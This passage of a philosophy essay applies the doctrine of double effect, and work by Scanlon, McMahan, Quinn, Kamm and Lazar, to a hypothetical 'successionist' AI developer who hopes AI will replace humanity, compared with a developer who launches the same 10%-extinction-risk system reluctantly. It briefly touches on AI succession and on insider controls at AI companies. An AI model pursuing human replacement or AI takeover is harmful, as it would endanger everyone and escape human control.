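Some critics would rather remove people with dangerous aims than wait to see what they do. An AI Frontiers essay calls the influence of utilitarianism in AI companies "a severe insider threat". It uses "utilitarians" to mean people who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. If AI systems could be far happier and far more numerous than people, that goal might favour giving AI systems the resources that people need to live.

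The essay mainly uses the employees' values as evidence of what they will do, so Scanlon could accept its argument. It says that some of them might risk human extinction for the sake of an enormous number of happy AIs, even if none of them endorses extinction.

But the evidence is thin. The essay points to two marriages and a shared house that connect senior people at Anthropic with founders of effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian sympathies. It also quotes philosophers outside the companies who are open to giving AIs power, though it acknowledges that one of them, Tom Davidson, was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human. None of this shows how an engineer would respond to a warning. A utilitarian who thought the surviving machines would feel nothing would have an overwhelming reason to stop, though one who expected them to be blissful might not.

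If the worry is about conduct, it should extend to people who would ignore a warning for other reasons, such as a large shareholding. It should also diminish when a company has good controls. Anthropic recommends that developers of AI that can automate top research restrict what insiders can do, "up to and including the company's CEO". Such controls would protect the public whether an insider was a utilitarian, a thief or a successionist, so no one would need to identify the insider's motives.

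Such controls wouldn't answer AI Frontiers' other argument, that it would be "profoundly undemocratic" to let a worldview that most of the public rejects guide this technology. That objection is about who should decide humanity's future, so it would apply even if utilitarian staff were certain to obey every rule. It would also apply to a well-meaning company that imposed a popular vision without asking anyone. Neither argument shows that an employee's private hope makes a permissible launch wrong.

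### The false friend

In Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon describes two cases in which having a conversation with a certain aim does seem wrong. In one, he tells a close friend about his plans to run for office, while she secretly intends to run for the same post. In the other, he tells his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but finds them ludicrous and plans to put them in a comic novel. Scanlon thinks he may have a complaint even if the novel never appears.

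Scanlon concludes that the friend does wrong by letting him confide on a false basis, not that the friend's intention makes the conversation wrong by itself. If the friend had admitted what he was thinking, Scanlon would have stopped talking. A stranger on a train who overheard the same story and thought of the same novel would not have broken any understanding with Scanlon.

Lillehammer explains that *Moral Dimensions* divides these cases into two kinds. In expectation cases, people enter a relationship only because they assume the other person has certain reasons. In expression cases, someone presents himself as having reasons that he lacks. The man who visits his dying aunt for the sake of her will could do wrong in either way. He could accept gifts he knows she gives only because she thinks he cares, or he could pretend to worry about her health.

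Scanlon considers a similar explanation of why a doctor may not let a patient die in order to use his organs. Patients allow hospital staff to do things to their bodies because they expect the staff to try to make them better. But Scanlon suspects that we can describe this understanding without mentioning intentions. Patients expect doctors to treat them, subject to other patients' needs for the same resources, and a doctor who withholds treatment breaks that understanding whatever his aim.

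Whether a developer lets people down depends on what they relied on when they dealt with him. If a successionist keeps his promise to test the system and switch it off when a warning appears, he has not let down people who relied only on that promise. But he has let down anyone who helped him because they thought he wanted humanity to survive.

### Staff, investors, users and the public

A secret successionist most clearly wrongs his staff. An engineer may spend years on a system because she believes the founder wants to cure diseases. She would leave if she knew he hoped it would kill her and her children. He doesn't have to lie to her, because employees don't think to ask about such a motive. Like the friend with the novel, he knows what she assumes and benefits from it. This kind of reliance is common, even if the deception is not. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because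 of its reputation for responsible practices.

An investor who bought shares because of the company's mission has the same complaint as the engineer. One who cares only about returns may not have relied on the founder's hopes for humanity, though he would presumably want to know that the founder hoped for an outcome in which no investor would receive any returns. If the founder lied to him about those hopes, the lie was wrong even if the truth would not have changed his decision to invest.

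Most users rely on a system to work, not on its maker's view of humanity's future. A user who chooses one company over another because it promises to protect humanity is more like the engineer. Regulators and voters may be too, if they allowed a launch after the founder assured them of his good intentions. He would then have obtained permission by deceit and could hardly cite it to defend the launch.

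This is harder to apply to a company, whose staff may disagree about its aims. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a dispute among AI leaders about whether people should willingly step aside for AI. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, the report said that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Handing decisions to AI is very different from human extinction. But if the report was right about his staff, someone who trusts the company because of his statement is relying on his ability to make the company follow it.

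Reluctant developers can also disappoint people who relied on them. Karnofsky says Anthropic always kept the right to revise its policy, but people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He accepts that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Someone who took a job there because of that impression has a fair complaint, but the company announced the change, which gave its staff a chance to reconsider. Similarly, the rival candidate in Scanlon's example would have behaved better if she had interrupted her friend to say that she was running too.

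Only people who had an understanding with the successionist can complain that he broke it. Most of the eight billion people a launch would endanger have never worked for him, invested in his company or listened to his promises. A farmer who has never heard of him can complain that he puts her at risk, but not that he betrayed her trust.

### The open successionist

Now suppose the successionist publishes his aims before he hires anyone. His staff and investors join knowing what he wants, so he doesn't deceive them, and other people can take precautions. Companies that dismiss employees for voicing such views may discourage this honesty. Regulators who want to predict what developers will do should be wary of giving them a reason to lie about their aims.

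Openness may expose him to a different objection. Scanlon says racial discrimination can involve an insult, because it expresses the view that some people are inferior. He thinks the crucial point is that many people share this attitude, so its victims lose important opportunities. Lillehammer replies that a single insult can be wrong without any such pattern. Asking someone for his papers may not be wrong in principle, but it seems wrong to ask only because one enjoys the display of power.

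An open successionist tells everyone alive that the world would be better without them. If Lillehammer is right, that could be a reason against the successionist's launch but not against the reluctant risk-taker's. But it would be strange to give this reason much weight. A successionist who kept his contempt secret would expose people to the same danger without publicly insulting them, and most of them would surely mind the danger more than the insult.

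His honesty doesn't give him anyone's permission either. Staff who accept the risk by joining him can accept it only for themselves. The farmer may now know what he hopes will happen to her, but she still hasn't agreed to let him try.

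## The case that aiming at harm can make an act wrong

The farmer can't accuse the successionist of betraying her trust, but she can point out that he is trying to kill her and that the reluctant risk-taker is not. Her chance of dying is 10% either way, so defenders of double effect have to explain why his aim gives her a stronger objection to his launch than to the risk-taker's.

### A stronger right against intended harm

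Quinn thought that people's rights not to be harmed depend partly on the intentions of those who threaten them. As McMahan explains this view, a right is harder to override when someone intends the harm than when he only foresees it. The intention strengthens a right that the act would infringe anyway.

A launch plausibly meets that condition. A developer who exposes the farmer to a one-in-ten chance of death without asking her infringes one of her rights, whatever he hopes will happen. If the reluctant risk-taker is permitted to launch, the cures must be valuable enough to override that right. But they might not be valuable enough to override her stronger right against the successionist.

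Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the cures could justify up to a billion expected deaths as a side effect, and that an intended death needs 1.5 times as much justification as an unintended one. If the launch carries 800 million expected deaths, the reluctant risk-taker may go ahead, but the successionist may not, because his 800 million intended deaths need as much justification as 1.2 billion unintended ones. If the cures could justify 1.5 billion unintended deaths, both developers would be permitted to launch.

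Quinn has to explain why an intention would strengthen a right, and he can't simply say that it is wrong to use people as a means. That would also condemn benefiting people as a means, as an employer does when she trains her staff to increase her profits. In *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, Reibetanz (1998) makes this objection to some other attempts to justify the doctrine. Quinn's explanation is that someone who intends harm presumes that the victims are available for his purposes. Reibetanz objects that people can do permissible things for reasons that are objectionable in the same way. For example, a tactical bomber might regard the children beside the factory as his to sacrifice. If that attitude makes an act wrong, his raid is wrong too, although the doctrine was supposed to permit it. Similarly, a developer who wants nobody to die may feel entitled to risk eight billion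 lives on her project.

A defender could reply that the attitude matters only when the plan depends on the harm. The tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if the children were elsewhere, whereas the successionist's plan fails unless people die. This reply preserves the doctrine's verdicts, but the attitude can't fully explain them, because two people who share the attitude may get different verdicts.

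### What can the victims object to?

The philosopher Frances Kamm denies that victims have a right of this kind. In a passage McMahan quotes, she imagines a terror bomber flying a raid that a tactical bomber could permissibly fly. The victims may resent the terror bomber's reason, but Kamm thinks they "can point to no grounds affecting them" that count against the raid. If Kamm is right, the farmer has no stronger objection to the successionist's launch than to the reluctant risk-taker's.

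Some rights do seem to depend on intentions. McMahan gives the example of the right not to be lied to, which only intentional deception can violate. If one stranger misdirects you by mistake and another does so to get you lost, you end up in the wrong place either way, but only the second stranger has violated that right. The example doesn't help the farmer's case much, though, because a liar abuses the trust his listener has placed in his words, and the farmer has placed no trust in the successionist.

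McMahan's main reply to Kamm is a case he calls the Altruistic Killer. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could save him by shooting the enemy first, but the gun's recoil would break several of your bones, and morality doesn't require you to make that sacrifice. You are willing to make it anyway until you realise that the man's organs could save several other people, so you decide to let him die. But the enemy might damage the organs, so you shoot the innocent man in the head yourself, breaking your bones after all.

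McMahan argues that, by Kamm's reasoning, the man has no complaint, because he would have died at the same time anyway and you weren't obliged to save him. Yet he surely had a right that you not shoot him. Kamm accepts that killing is often worse than letting die, so she needs to allow for such rights. McMahan suggests that if a victim can have a right against an act that leaves him no worse off, he may also have an especially strong right against being killed on purpose.

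People sometimes accept a killing because the victim would have died anyway. In a case from Bernard Williams, a soldier is about to execute twenty villagers but offers to spare nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Most people think the traveller may do it. McMahan doesn't try to settle exactly when this justification works, but he notes that the Altruistic Killer could have saved the man he shoots.

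A better reply open to Kamm is that people have rights against what others do to them, but not against their reasons for doing it. Shooting a man is a different act from standing by while someone else shoots him, and an onlooker could tell them apart, but no onlooker could tell the two launches apart. The Altruistic Killer undermines the idea that a victim's rights depend only on how he fares, but it gives us no reason to think that they depend on anyone's aims.

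### Solidarity with the people at risk

Stuchlik (2022), in *Intention and Wrongdoing*, defends double effect on a different basis. He argues that we should judge how people treat one another by a standard of solidarity between human beings, which he bases on human dignity. In the chapter *Double Effect and the Morality of Solidarity* (2021), he says that this standard requires concern and goodwill towards each person, and that conduct that deviates from it is wrong. He derives from the standard a duty to help others, a strict constraint against intentional harm, and requirements to keep unintended harm proportionate and to take due care.

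Stuchlik holds that intentionally harming someone expresses a desire to harm them. The successionist's launch would therefore be wrong, because he can't show the farmer goodwill by trying to kill her. The reluctant risk-taker can't excuse herself just by saying that she intends no harm, since Stuchlik also condemns reckless conduct that causes harm as a side effect. If she risked everyone's life for a slightly better painkiller, she would be showing little concern for them. But if the cures justify the risk and she has taken due care, her launch, unlike his, is compatible with solidarity.

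This account may seem to give the wrong reason for not killing people. A pilot deciding whether to bomb a village needs to hear only that innocent people live there, not that bombing them would deviate from a standard. A defender of solidarity can answer that the standard explains why the villagers matter, and that the pilot doesn't have to think about the standard.

It is harder to explain why a lack of goodwill would make an act wrong. The nephew who visits his dying aunt only for her money shows her no goodwill, but it is permissible for him to visit. Stuchlik could distinguish a lack of goodwill from ill will, since the nephew doesn't care about his aunt, whereas the successionist wants the farmer dead. But Thomson's vengeful doctor also acts out of ill will, and many people think it is permissible for her to give her patient the drug he is begging for. Anyone who agrees with Thomson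 about the doctor will probably say that the successionist's ill will is a reason to blame him but doesn't make his act wrong.

The view that aiming at harm can make an act wrong has more support when the harm is an end in itself. Thomas Nagel, whose argument Moschella discusses, wrote that evil should repel us and that someone who aims at it, even as a means, lets it guide his action. Jonathan Bennett, a leading critic of double effect, found this persuasive only when the evil is the agent's end. Moschella replies that an agent also directs his action towards his means. The terror bomber seeks out civilians, while the tactical bomber will, if he can, use a more accurate bomb or wait until fewer civilians are nearby.

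The two developers in the matched pair show no such difference in steering, since both have already built the same system and neither can control it after launch. But a successionist who wants extinction for its own sake is among the cases where Bennett thought Nagel had a point. McMahan similarly wrote in 1994 that it was relatively uncontroversial that causing harm as an end in itself is wrong, except perhaps when people deserve it. So someone could condemn this successionist's launch while doubting that there is anything special about harming people as a means.

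### How much can an aim weigh?

Even if a developer's aims matter morally, they may not matter enough to change whether a launch is permissible. The people at risk have the same chance of dying in both launches, and the sick have the same chance of a cure. It is hard to see how one developer's aim could outweigh benefits large enough to justify risking eight billion lives.

McMahan's own examples seem to support this objection. He would prevent a hundred accidental deaths and one broken leg rather than a hundred murders, so he treats the wickedness of the murders as less important than the broken leg. If wrongful intentions matter so little, they could apparently make launching wrong only when the other reasons for and against it were almost evenly balanced.

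McMahan would reply that the example concerns what we should prevent other people from doing. He points out that opponents of consequentialism commonly believe it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. Yet a bystander who could prevent either the one killing or the two should presumably prevent the two. So a consideration that carries little weight for onlookers can still constrain the person who acts. This reply makes McMahan's view consistent, but it leaves open how much weight the successionist should give his own intention.

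Moschella offers a reason for having stricter rules about intended harm. Nobody can avoid causing some harm as a side effect, because choosing one good always means neglecting others. A government that builds a hospital in one town, for example, leaves people in another with a longer ambulance journey. But everyone can always avoid aiming at harm, so people can obey an absolute rule against aiming at it, though not one against causing it. This explains why an absolute prohibition would have to concern intentions, but someone who doubts that there are any absolute prohibitions can accept this and still ask what the successionist's intention adds.

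Quinn's version isn't absolute, so the answer depends on how much extra justification intended harm needs. If it needs 50% more, as in the example above, the successionist's aim changes the verdict only when the cures could justify at least 800 million but fewer than 1.2 billion expected deaths. A larger increase would widen that range, and more sick people would have to go without a cure because of what one developer wanted. Nobody has a principled way of choosing the increase. This makes the successionist's case hard to judge unless the number of deaths the cures could justify is well outside the range, but it isn't a decisive objection, since nobody can say exactly how much a promise weighs either.

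An intention can also count against an act without making it wrong. McMahan thinks the doctrine should imply that there is a special objection to a nephew sending his rich uncle into a storm in the hope that lightning will kill him. But he adds that it needn't imply that the nephew is guilty of murder.

### Terrorism and war

Many people are more confident about particular cases than about any of these explanations. In 1956 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe protested when Oxford awarded an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had authorised the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As Stuchlik recounts, she held that killing innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, but that killing them in an attack on a military target is not necessarily murder, even if their deaths are statistically certain.

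Most people agree that terrorism is almost always wrong and that fighting a war is sometimes permissible, even though nearly every war kills innocent bystanders. McMahan uses this agreement to challenge critics of double effect. Critics who appeal to intuitions about pilots and trolleys can hardly ignore one that is more widely shared than any of those. If the terrorist's aim doesn't explain the difference, they need to say what does. McMahan examines five answers.

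Bennett's answer is that terror bombing may be permissible. He requires both the terror bomber and the tactical bomber to consider the harm to civilians and look for less lethal alternatives. McMahan thinks this is consistent but amounts to accepting terrorism as a tactic. Another answer is to judge unintended killing as strictly as we judge terrorism. That is consistent too, but it would rule out war in practice, because almost all modern wars kill large numbers of bystanders.

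Lionel McPherson suggests that terrorism by groups such as al Qaeda is distinctively wrong because the people they claim to represent haven't authorised it. McMahan replies that democracies authorised the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War, and that popular support for a massacre makes it more horrifying. If a resistance movement attacked only an occupying army, its attacks wouldn't be objectionable in the way that terrorism is, even if its compatriots hadn't authorised them. McPherson's suggestion resembles the complaint that it would be undemocratic to let successionists decide humanity's future. If a country voted to launch a system to wipe out everyone else, the vote would remove part of that complaint, but hardly anyone would think the launch more acceptable.

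Thomson said in 1991 that the higher stakes in war could explain why tactical bombing is permissible, and suggested that terror bombing is usually or always unnecessary for any acceptable purpose. McMahan objects that terrorism would then be permissible whenever it worked slightly better than attacking military targets, as many military leaders have thought it did. By 2008 Thomson had come to believe that a bystander may not even turn a runaway trolley from five people towards one. McMahan doesn't believe that war changes the moral rules, and he argues that if it doesn't, Thomson's new view leads to pacifism in practice and would condemn the Allies for fighting the Nazis.

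Scanlon answers that only a military advantage can justify killing civilians in war. McMahan tests this claim with an imagined "eliminationist" bomber. The enemy government holds regular referendums on its unjust war and surrenders automatically if support falls below a certain level. The bomber kills enough of the war's supporters to bring about a surrender, without terrorising anybody. McMahan argues that a military advantage has value only as a way of achieving a just cause. If such an advantage can justify killing civilians, he sees no reason why killing them to achieve the cause directly should be worse. So he thinks Scanlon would have to permit this raid, which most people would condemn.

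Scanlon could reply that the civilians' deaths contribute to victory only in the eliminationist's raid, and that nobody may justify killing people by what others gain from their deaths. McMahan doubts that this causal difference can matter apart from anyone's intentions. He imagines a tactical bomber who attacks a military facility and wins the war sooner than expected because the civilian deaths happen to frighten the enemy into surrender. That accident doesn't make the raid wrong. But Scanlon can agree, because destroying the facility would have been enough to justify the raid, so the example doesn't refute his rule. The rule also explains why the eliminationist acts wrongly. Scanlon therefore has an answer to the terrorism argument, though perhaps only people who already doubt that intentions matter would find it convincing.

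McMahan's final argument is that intention provides one simple explanation of our beliefs about war, terrorism and trolleys, while Scanlon needs a separate exception for each. This is an advantage, but McMahan admits that he might not think to make intention relevant if he were designing morality from scratch. His argument also supports a verdict on the matched pair less directly than it supports one on terrorism. Most terrorist attacks have no military target, so we can condemn them for what they do. The two launches do the same thing, so anyone who treats them differently has to rely on intention alone.

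### The extra bit of track

The loop case challenges this simple explanation, because the bystander who turns the trolley uses one man's death to save five people. Thomson once argued that the bystander may do so, because turning the trolley is permissible without the loop and an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference. She later rejected the premise that turning the trolley is permissible without the loop.

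McMahan replied that the bystander would have to free the man if she got the chance, even though she needs his body to stop the trolley. Someone confident that diverting the trolley is permissible in the original loop case could say that she may leave him there. McMahan has no argument against this answer except the belief, which many people share, that she must free him.

However, the loop case is less relevant to the successionist than to the terror bomber. The bystander wants to save five lives and would be glad if something else stopped the trolley, but a successionist who wants people dead for its own sake would be disappointed if they survived. We could therefore conclude that killing as a means is sometimes permissible without settling whether the successionist acts wrongly.

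### Pairs that differ only in intention

Uwe Steinhoff thinks the usual examples are misleading because they vary more than the intention. A terror bomber and a tactical bomber typically attack different targets in different ways, so we may be reacting to those differences. He argues that the doctrine of double effect loses its appeal when only the intention varies.

Moschella discusses two of the pairs of cases Steinhoff uses. In one, which he takes from Alexander Sarch, Alan accepts money to burn down a building, knowing that a man inside will die. Bobby accepts money to kill the man by burning down the building. Both regret the death but care more about the money. Moschella agrees with Steinhoff that they are equally culpable, but she doesn't think this counts against double effect. The doctrine permits unintended harm only with adequate justification, and Alan has none. He is in the same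 position as Foot's merchants, who sold poisonous cooking oil to make a living.

In Steinhoff's other pair of cases, someone pursuing a just cause throws a grenade in front of a pedestrian. In one version he intends the pedestrian to die, and in the other he only foresees that he will. Steinhoff finds both equally justifiable or unjustifiable. Moschella objects that Steinhoff never says what the cause is or why the thrower can't wait until the pedestrian has passed. Without that information, we may think nobody should throw the grenade.

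Moschella proposes a better pair of cases. A bystander can save five people by turning a trolley towards a local politician whose policies she considers harmful. In the first version, she turns it only to save the five. In the second, she also turns it to kill the politician and end those policies. Moschella believes that the bystander acts rightly in the first version and wrongly in the second. She asks us to imagine the bystander honestly explaining her reasons to the politician's widower. In the first version, the bystander could truthfully tell him that politics had nothing to do with it.

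This pair answers Steinhoff's complaint, because the two versions have the same track, the same victims and the same justification. It also closely resembles the matched pair, except that the successionist is worse than the bystander, who does want to save the five. But the widower's reaction is poor evidence about permissibility. He would surely be horrified to learn that his wife's killer had wanted her dead, even if he accepted that someone had to turn the trolley. Scanlon would expect that reaction, because he thinks the bystander's reasons affect what her act means to the widower. Moschella's view also seems to imply that the bystander who can't put politics out of her mind should let five people die.

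### What people say about such cases

The best-known pair of cases in this debate is turning a trolley and pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Moschella doesn't think this pair tests the doctrine. On her narrow account of intention, the person who pushes the man intends only to block the trolley with the man's body, and the push is wrong because it is unfair. Psychologists have a different worry, that pushing someone involves personal contact and turning a switch doesn't.

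*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants, to measure how much the distinction affects moral judgement. It included only studies that asked what someone ought to do, and left out those that measured only blame or judgements of character. On average, people were more critical of harm as a means than of harm as a side effect. On rating scales, the average difference was 0.57 standard deviations when the same people judged both kinds of case and 0.87 when different people did. In studies that asked for a yes or no, the odds that someone would approve were almost five times as high when the harm was a side effect.

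Most of that difference disappeared when there was no personal contact. The differences on the rating scales fell to 0.24 and 0.41, and the odds of approval were only about twice as high for harm caused as a side effect as for harm caused as a means. At that ratio, if 70% of people approved of causing a harm as a side effect, about 52% would approve of causing it as a means.

So without contact, the difference usually isn't large enough to turn majority approval into majority disapproval. Feltz and May list four studies of the loop case, in which 48%, 56%, 89% and 77% of participants said that the bystander may turn the trolley. The figures were 62%, 72%, 89% and 77% in a comparison case where a boulder behind the man would stop the trolley, so that his death is a side effect. The majority verdict changed only in the first study. By contrast, the share who approve typically falls from around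 85% for turning a switch to 12% for pushing a man off a bridge.

These results are compatible with several explanations, and Feltz and May don't decisively favour any of them. People might object to personal contact itself. Or contact might help them notice that the agent is using someone, much as opening your eyes helps you see that an object is red without making it red. Feltz and May also point out that an average can hide disagreement, since half the population might care a great deal about the distinction and the other half not at all.

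A more basic limitation is that most of the studies vary the role a death plays in bringing about a good result, whereas the launches in the matched pair differ only in what each developer wants. Markoč's small survey about a badly motivated bomber is closer, and a majority of its respondents called the raid impermissible. But none of the participants in these studies judged an agent who risks everyone's life because he hopes they will die.

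Feltz and May also suggest that the distinction between means and side effects might matter most for harms that people are generally entitled to risk, such as damage to property. We don't usually think that anyone is entitled to risk killing others, whether as a means or as a side effect. This may explain why intuitions about the developers are hard to interpret. Someone who condemns both launches in the matched pair may be responding to a one-in-ten chance of eight billion deaths. We would learn what she thinks about intention only if she first agreed that the cures could justify that risk.

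## When the harm is only probable

When a pilot bombs a hospital or a trolley runs down a workman, everyone in the example knows beforehand that people will die. Each launch in the matched pair has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, but will probably kill nobody. Defenders of double effect therefore have to say whether aiming at an unlikely death is as objectionable as aiming at a certain one. Whatever their view of aims, anyone who defends either launch also has to explain what could justify that risk.

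### Double effect with uncertain deaths

Many people think a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, but may not save the five by leading an unsuspecting person onto the main track. Nelkin and Rickless (2023), in *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty*, ask what happens if the person led onto the track has only a small or moderate chance of dying.

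In Lillehammer's summary of their chapter in *The Trolley Problem*, they treat exposure to a risk as a kind of harm, in addition to any injury or death that follows. They hold that innocent people have a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. As with any other harm, direct agency is harder to justify than indirect agency, so if the ordinary doctrine of double effect is sound, a probabilistic version is sound too.

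This conclusion gives people who reject the ordinary doctrine of double effect no reason to accept the new one. But it does mean that the successionist cannot excuse himself by saying that double effect is about killing and he is only taking a chance.

If risk is itself a harm, the actions of some people who don't want anyone to die also become harder to justify. Suppose a government launches a dangerous system because the danger will frighten its rivals into signing a treaty. The government needs people to be at risk, but it would be delighted if they all survived. On the ordinary doctrine, any deaths would be a side effect. But if the risk counts as a harm, the government inflicts that harm as a means, and needs a stronger justification than a developer who imposes the same risk while trying to cure diseases.

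An aim to kill plausibly counts for less when it is less likely to succeed. Suppose the successionist's system had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, which amounts to eight expected deaths, and would otherwise cure several major diseases. If his aim counted as heavily at these odds as at any others, the launch might still be wrong, and sick people would have to go without the cures because of a risk that hardly anyone would worry about. With the earlier multiplier of 1.5, his aim adds the equivalent of four deaths at these odds, which makes no practical difference, compared with 400 million at 10%.

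The absolute form of the doctrine can't make this adjustment, because it forbids trying to kill innocent people however low the chance of success. But uncertainty is less of a problem for it than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that nobody can plausibly forbid every act that might kill an innocent person, since that would rule out driving a friend to the airport. A rule against aiming at deaths still permits the drive. The Encyclopedia also notes that people may be unsure of their own motives, but the successionist has no such doubt.

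### Twice the risk, twice the wrong?

Nelkin and Rickless argue that we shouldn't expect the seriousness of a wrong to rise in proportion to the risk, so a 20% risk of killing someone may not be twice as wrong as a 10% risk.

Ordinary moral judgements don't seem to scale linearly with the probability of harm either. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a man can save two people by making it more likely that four bystanders will die. Participants were confident that he should raise the bystanders' risk from 0% to 25% and that he should not raise it from 75% to 100%, although each choice adds one expected death. Other participants, who had to choose between raising the risk from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, showed no significant preference, although the first option adds 19 times as much risk.

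Nelkin and colleagues suggest that people may have an especially strong right against being put at a 100% risk of death, but they say someone would still have to explain why. The second result makes explanations of this sort hard to believe.

Raising a safe bystander's risk of death to 95% takes away nearly all their chance of living, and it is strange to treat that as no worse than taking away someone's last 5% chance.

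They also found that people who saw only one plan gave similar ratings to certainly killing one bystander and to taking a 25% chance of killing four. People who had to choose between the two plans preferred the 25% chance. A launch is a similar gamble, with a 10% chance of killing eight billion people instead of the certainty of killing 800 million. But no participant judged a gamble that might kill everyone. The experiments also varied the numbers and the odds but not the agent's aim, so we can't learn from them whether people apply double effect to risks.

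### Lazar's demolition worker

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) asks how risk affects the wrongness of an act that turns out to kill someone. In the paper's example, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building to clear a site for development and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, there are no signs of life, and she puts the chance that someone is inside at 1%. In the other, she hears a voice that could be a television, and she puts the chance at 80%.

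Most philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame in the second version, or that only the second demolition was wrong given what she knew. But they would also say that the two killings are equally bad in light of all the facts, since Bruce dies either way. Lazar instead thinks the killing itself is a graver wrong to Bruce when the risk was higher, even if other reasons could sometimes outweigh that wrong.

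Lazar's first argument is about disrespect. If Allie demolishes the building despite an 80% risk of killing an innocent person, she must value the profits at least 0.8 times as much as not killing someone. She therefore values not killing someone at no more than 1.25 times the profits. If she goes ahead at a 1% risk, the limit is 100 times the profits, which may still be too low but is far less insulting. Lazar doesn't think her action is less disrespectful if she regrets Bruce's death, or even if she believes she is sending him to heaven. He might say the same of a successionist who acts out of compassion for future minds.

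Lazar's second argument is about security, by which he means being safe from wrongful harm without having to rely on luck. If Allie goes ahead when the chance of killing someone is 80%, she shows that she would do so at any chance up to 80%, whereas going ahead at 1% shows only that she would accept a chance of up to 1%. Bruce's safety therefore depends more on luck when she goes ahead at 80%. Lazar thinks this is bad for Bruce because it gives him less control over his life, and because being secure partly consists in other people caring what happens to you.

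Lazar thinks the wrong is roughly proportional to the chance that the act will kill, which is close to the linear relationship that Nelkin and Rickless reject. This disagreement doesn't affect the comparison between the two developers, who both run a 10% risk, but it does affect how much a developer improves her conduct by reducing the risk.

For Lazar, the relevant odds are the ones the agent sincerely and sanely believes. If a developer talks himself into a risk of zero while knowing better, that belief doesn't count in his favour. An honest mistake shows less disrespect. Lazar imagines that Allie hears a human cry in central London and takes it for a bushbaby. She has been very stupid, but she hasn't shown the contempt for Bruce that she would have shown if she had recognised the cry. Similarly, if a developer sincerely misread alarming test results, launching might be impermissible given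 the evidence without showing much disrespect for anyone.

### What the launches reveal

We can apply Lazar's calculation to the reluctant risk-taker. Let B be how good she thinks the cures would be, and C how bad she thinks everyone's death would be. Launching has a 90% chance of producing the cures and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If she thinks launching is at least as good as not launching, then 0.9B must be at least 0.1C, which means she thinks everyone's death would be at most nine times as bad as the cures would be good.

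If she counted only lives, and counted them equally, the cures would have to save about 890 million people, roughly the number who die worldwide in 15 years. Whether she shows disrespect depends on what her system would cure. A nine-to-one ratio would be monstrous for a baldness treatment but might be defensible for an end to most fatal diseases.

The calculation assumes that she must either launch now or never launch. If another year of testing would cut the risk to 2%, launching today means accepting 640 million extra expected deaths to have the cures a year sooner. Her willingness to make that trade is much better evidence of how she values other people's lives than the ratio of nine to one.

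We can't calculate how many cures the successionist would trade for everyone's survival, because he isn't giving up anything he values by putting their survival at risk. He counts replacement as a gain, so both possible results of the launch may look good to him, and he would launch even if the cures were worthless. Nor would a lower risk show that he respected us more. If the reluctant risk-taker refused to launch until the risk was down to 1%, she might value everyone's survival at as much as 99 times the cures. A successionist who launched at 1% would have the same attitude to us as before, with a smaller chance of getting the replacement he wants.

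If disrespect makes a killing worse, as Lazar thinks, the successionist's launch appears worse than the reluctant risk-taker's at the same odds. Lazar's argument from security distinguishes the two launches less clearly, because the farmer's survival depends equally on luck in both, though only the reluctant risk-taker cares whether she survives.

### What belongs to the act

The successionist would also have launched at 50%, and more eagerly, which raises the question of whether this makes his launch worse. Lazar considers a similar question about a case in which Allie believes the risk is 1% but would have gone ahead at 80%. He finds the case difficult, but he is inclined to say that her readiness to run the higher risk is a fact about her and not about what she did. By acting, she committed herself only to accepting a 1% risk.

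He compares her to Alf, a racist who gets drunk and attacks a man called Rajiv because Alf is looking for a fight. Alf might have attacked Rajiv out of racism on another night. Rajiv can be dismayed by that, but it isn't part of his complaint about this assault.

On this view, a reluctant developer who would have launched at 50% is a worse person than one who would have stopped at 11%, but their launches at 10% are equally wrong. The successionist's willingness to launch at 50% likewise bears on his character, not on how wrong his launch at 10% is. But his aim is part of his action, because Lazar takes an action to consist of "the physical act, and her reasons for doing it". The successionist launched because he favoured replacement, so he resembles an Alf who attacked Rajiv because of Rajiv's race.

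Thomson and Scanlon would object that Lazar defines the act to include the agent's reasons. They could say that disrespect affects how much we should blame Allie but doesn't change the wrong she does. Lazar answers that someone can act wrongly without being blameworthy. If someone had secretly given Allie a drug that made her reckless, the demolition at 80% would be just as disrespectful and just as wrong, but she would probably be blameless. He also argues that if Allie knows one option disrespects Bruce more than another, she has a reason to choose the less disrespectful one, so disrespect must affect what she should do.

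That last argument is stronger for risks than for aims. Allie can avoid disrespecting Bruce by searching the building, and nobody doubts that she can choose to do so. The successionist can avoid his kind of disrespect only by not launching or by launching for a different reason, and Scanlon denies that people can choose their reasons. Lazar would let aims count. His *Duty and Doubt* lists the claim that intentions can matter to permissibility among the principles he thinks deontologists typically accept. But someone could accept everything he says about Allie and still reject that claim.

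### More bullets in the revolver

Lazar's principle faces a challenge when the killing is intentional. Suppose Allie points a six-chamber revolver at Bruce, spins the cylinder, pulls the trigger and kills him. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that it didn't matter how many bullets she had loaded.

Lazar thinks that killing someone wrongs them more gravely when the act was more likely to kill them. If the chamber had been empty and Bruce had survived, Allie would have wronged him more by loading three bullets than by loading one, and Lazar sees no reason why killing him should weaken his complaint about the extra risk. He then imagines a revolver with 1,000 chambers. Surely, he says, Allie wrongs Bruce more gravely by loading 999 bullets than by loading one. He suspects that people miss the difference because her malice distracts them from everything else that is wrong with what she does.

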